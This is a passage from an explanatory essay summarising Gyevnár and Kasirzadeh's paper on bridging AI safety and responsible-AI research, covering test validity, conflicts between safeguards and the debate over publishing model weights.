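More recently, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* argued for more of what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging, which they found in only 59 papers. They look for problems that both fields already study, rather than trying to reconcile the communities or their philosophies. One such problem is how to tell whether a test of an AI system measures what it is supposed to measure. Another is how safeguards interfere with each other. For example, methods for reducing toxic language in a model can bias it against marginalised groups, so researchers may disagree about whether those methods are protective or discriminatory.

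Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that cooperation of this kind can produce a "false consensus" that hides real disagreement, and they accept that some conflicts between the fields have no solution. They want researchers to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values, but concede that open confrontation can be useful because it exposes whose evidence counts and who has power. Companies could also cite the other field's concerns as cover without changing their work.

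Researchers disagree, for example, about whether companies should publish model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Publishing them lets anyone run the model and remove its safeguards, which alarms researchers who worry about biological weapons. Those who worry about concentrated power are alarmed by secrecy, because it leaves a few companies in control. Both groups could sign a statement in favour of "responsible openness" and still disagree about whether to publish the next model.
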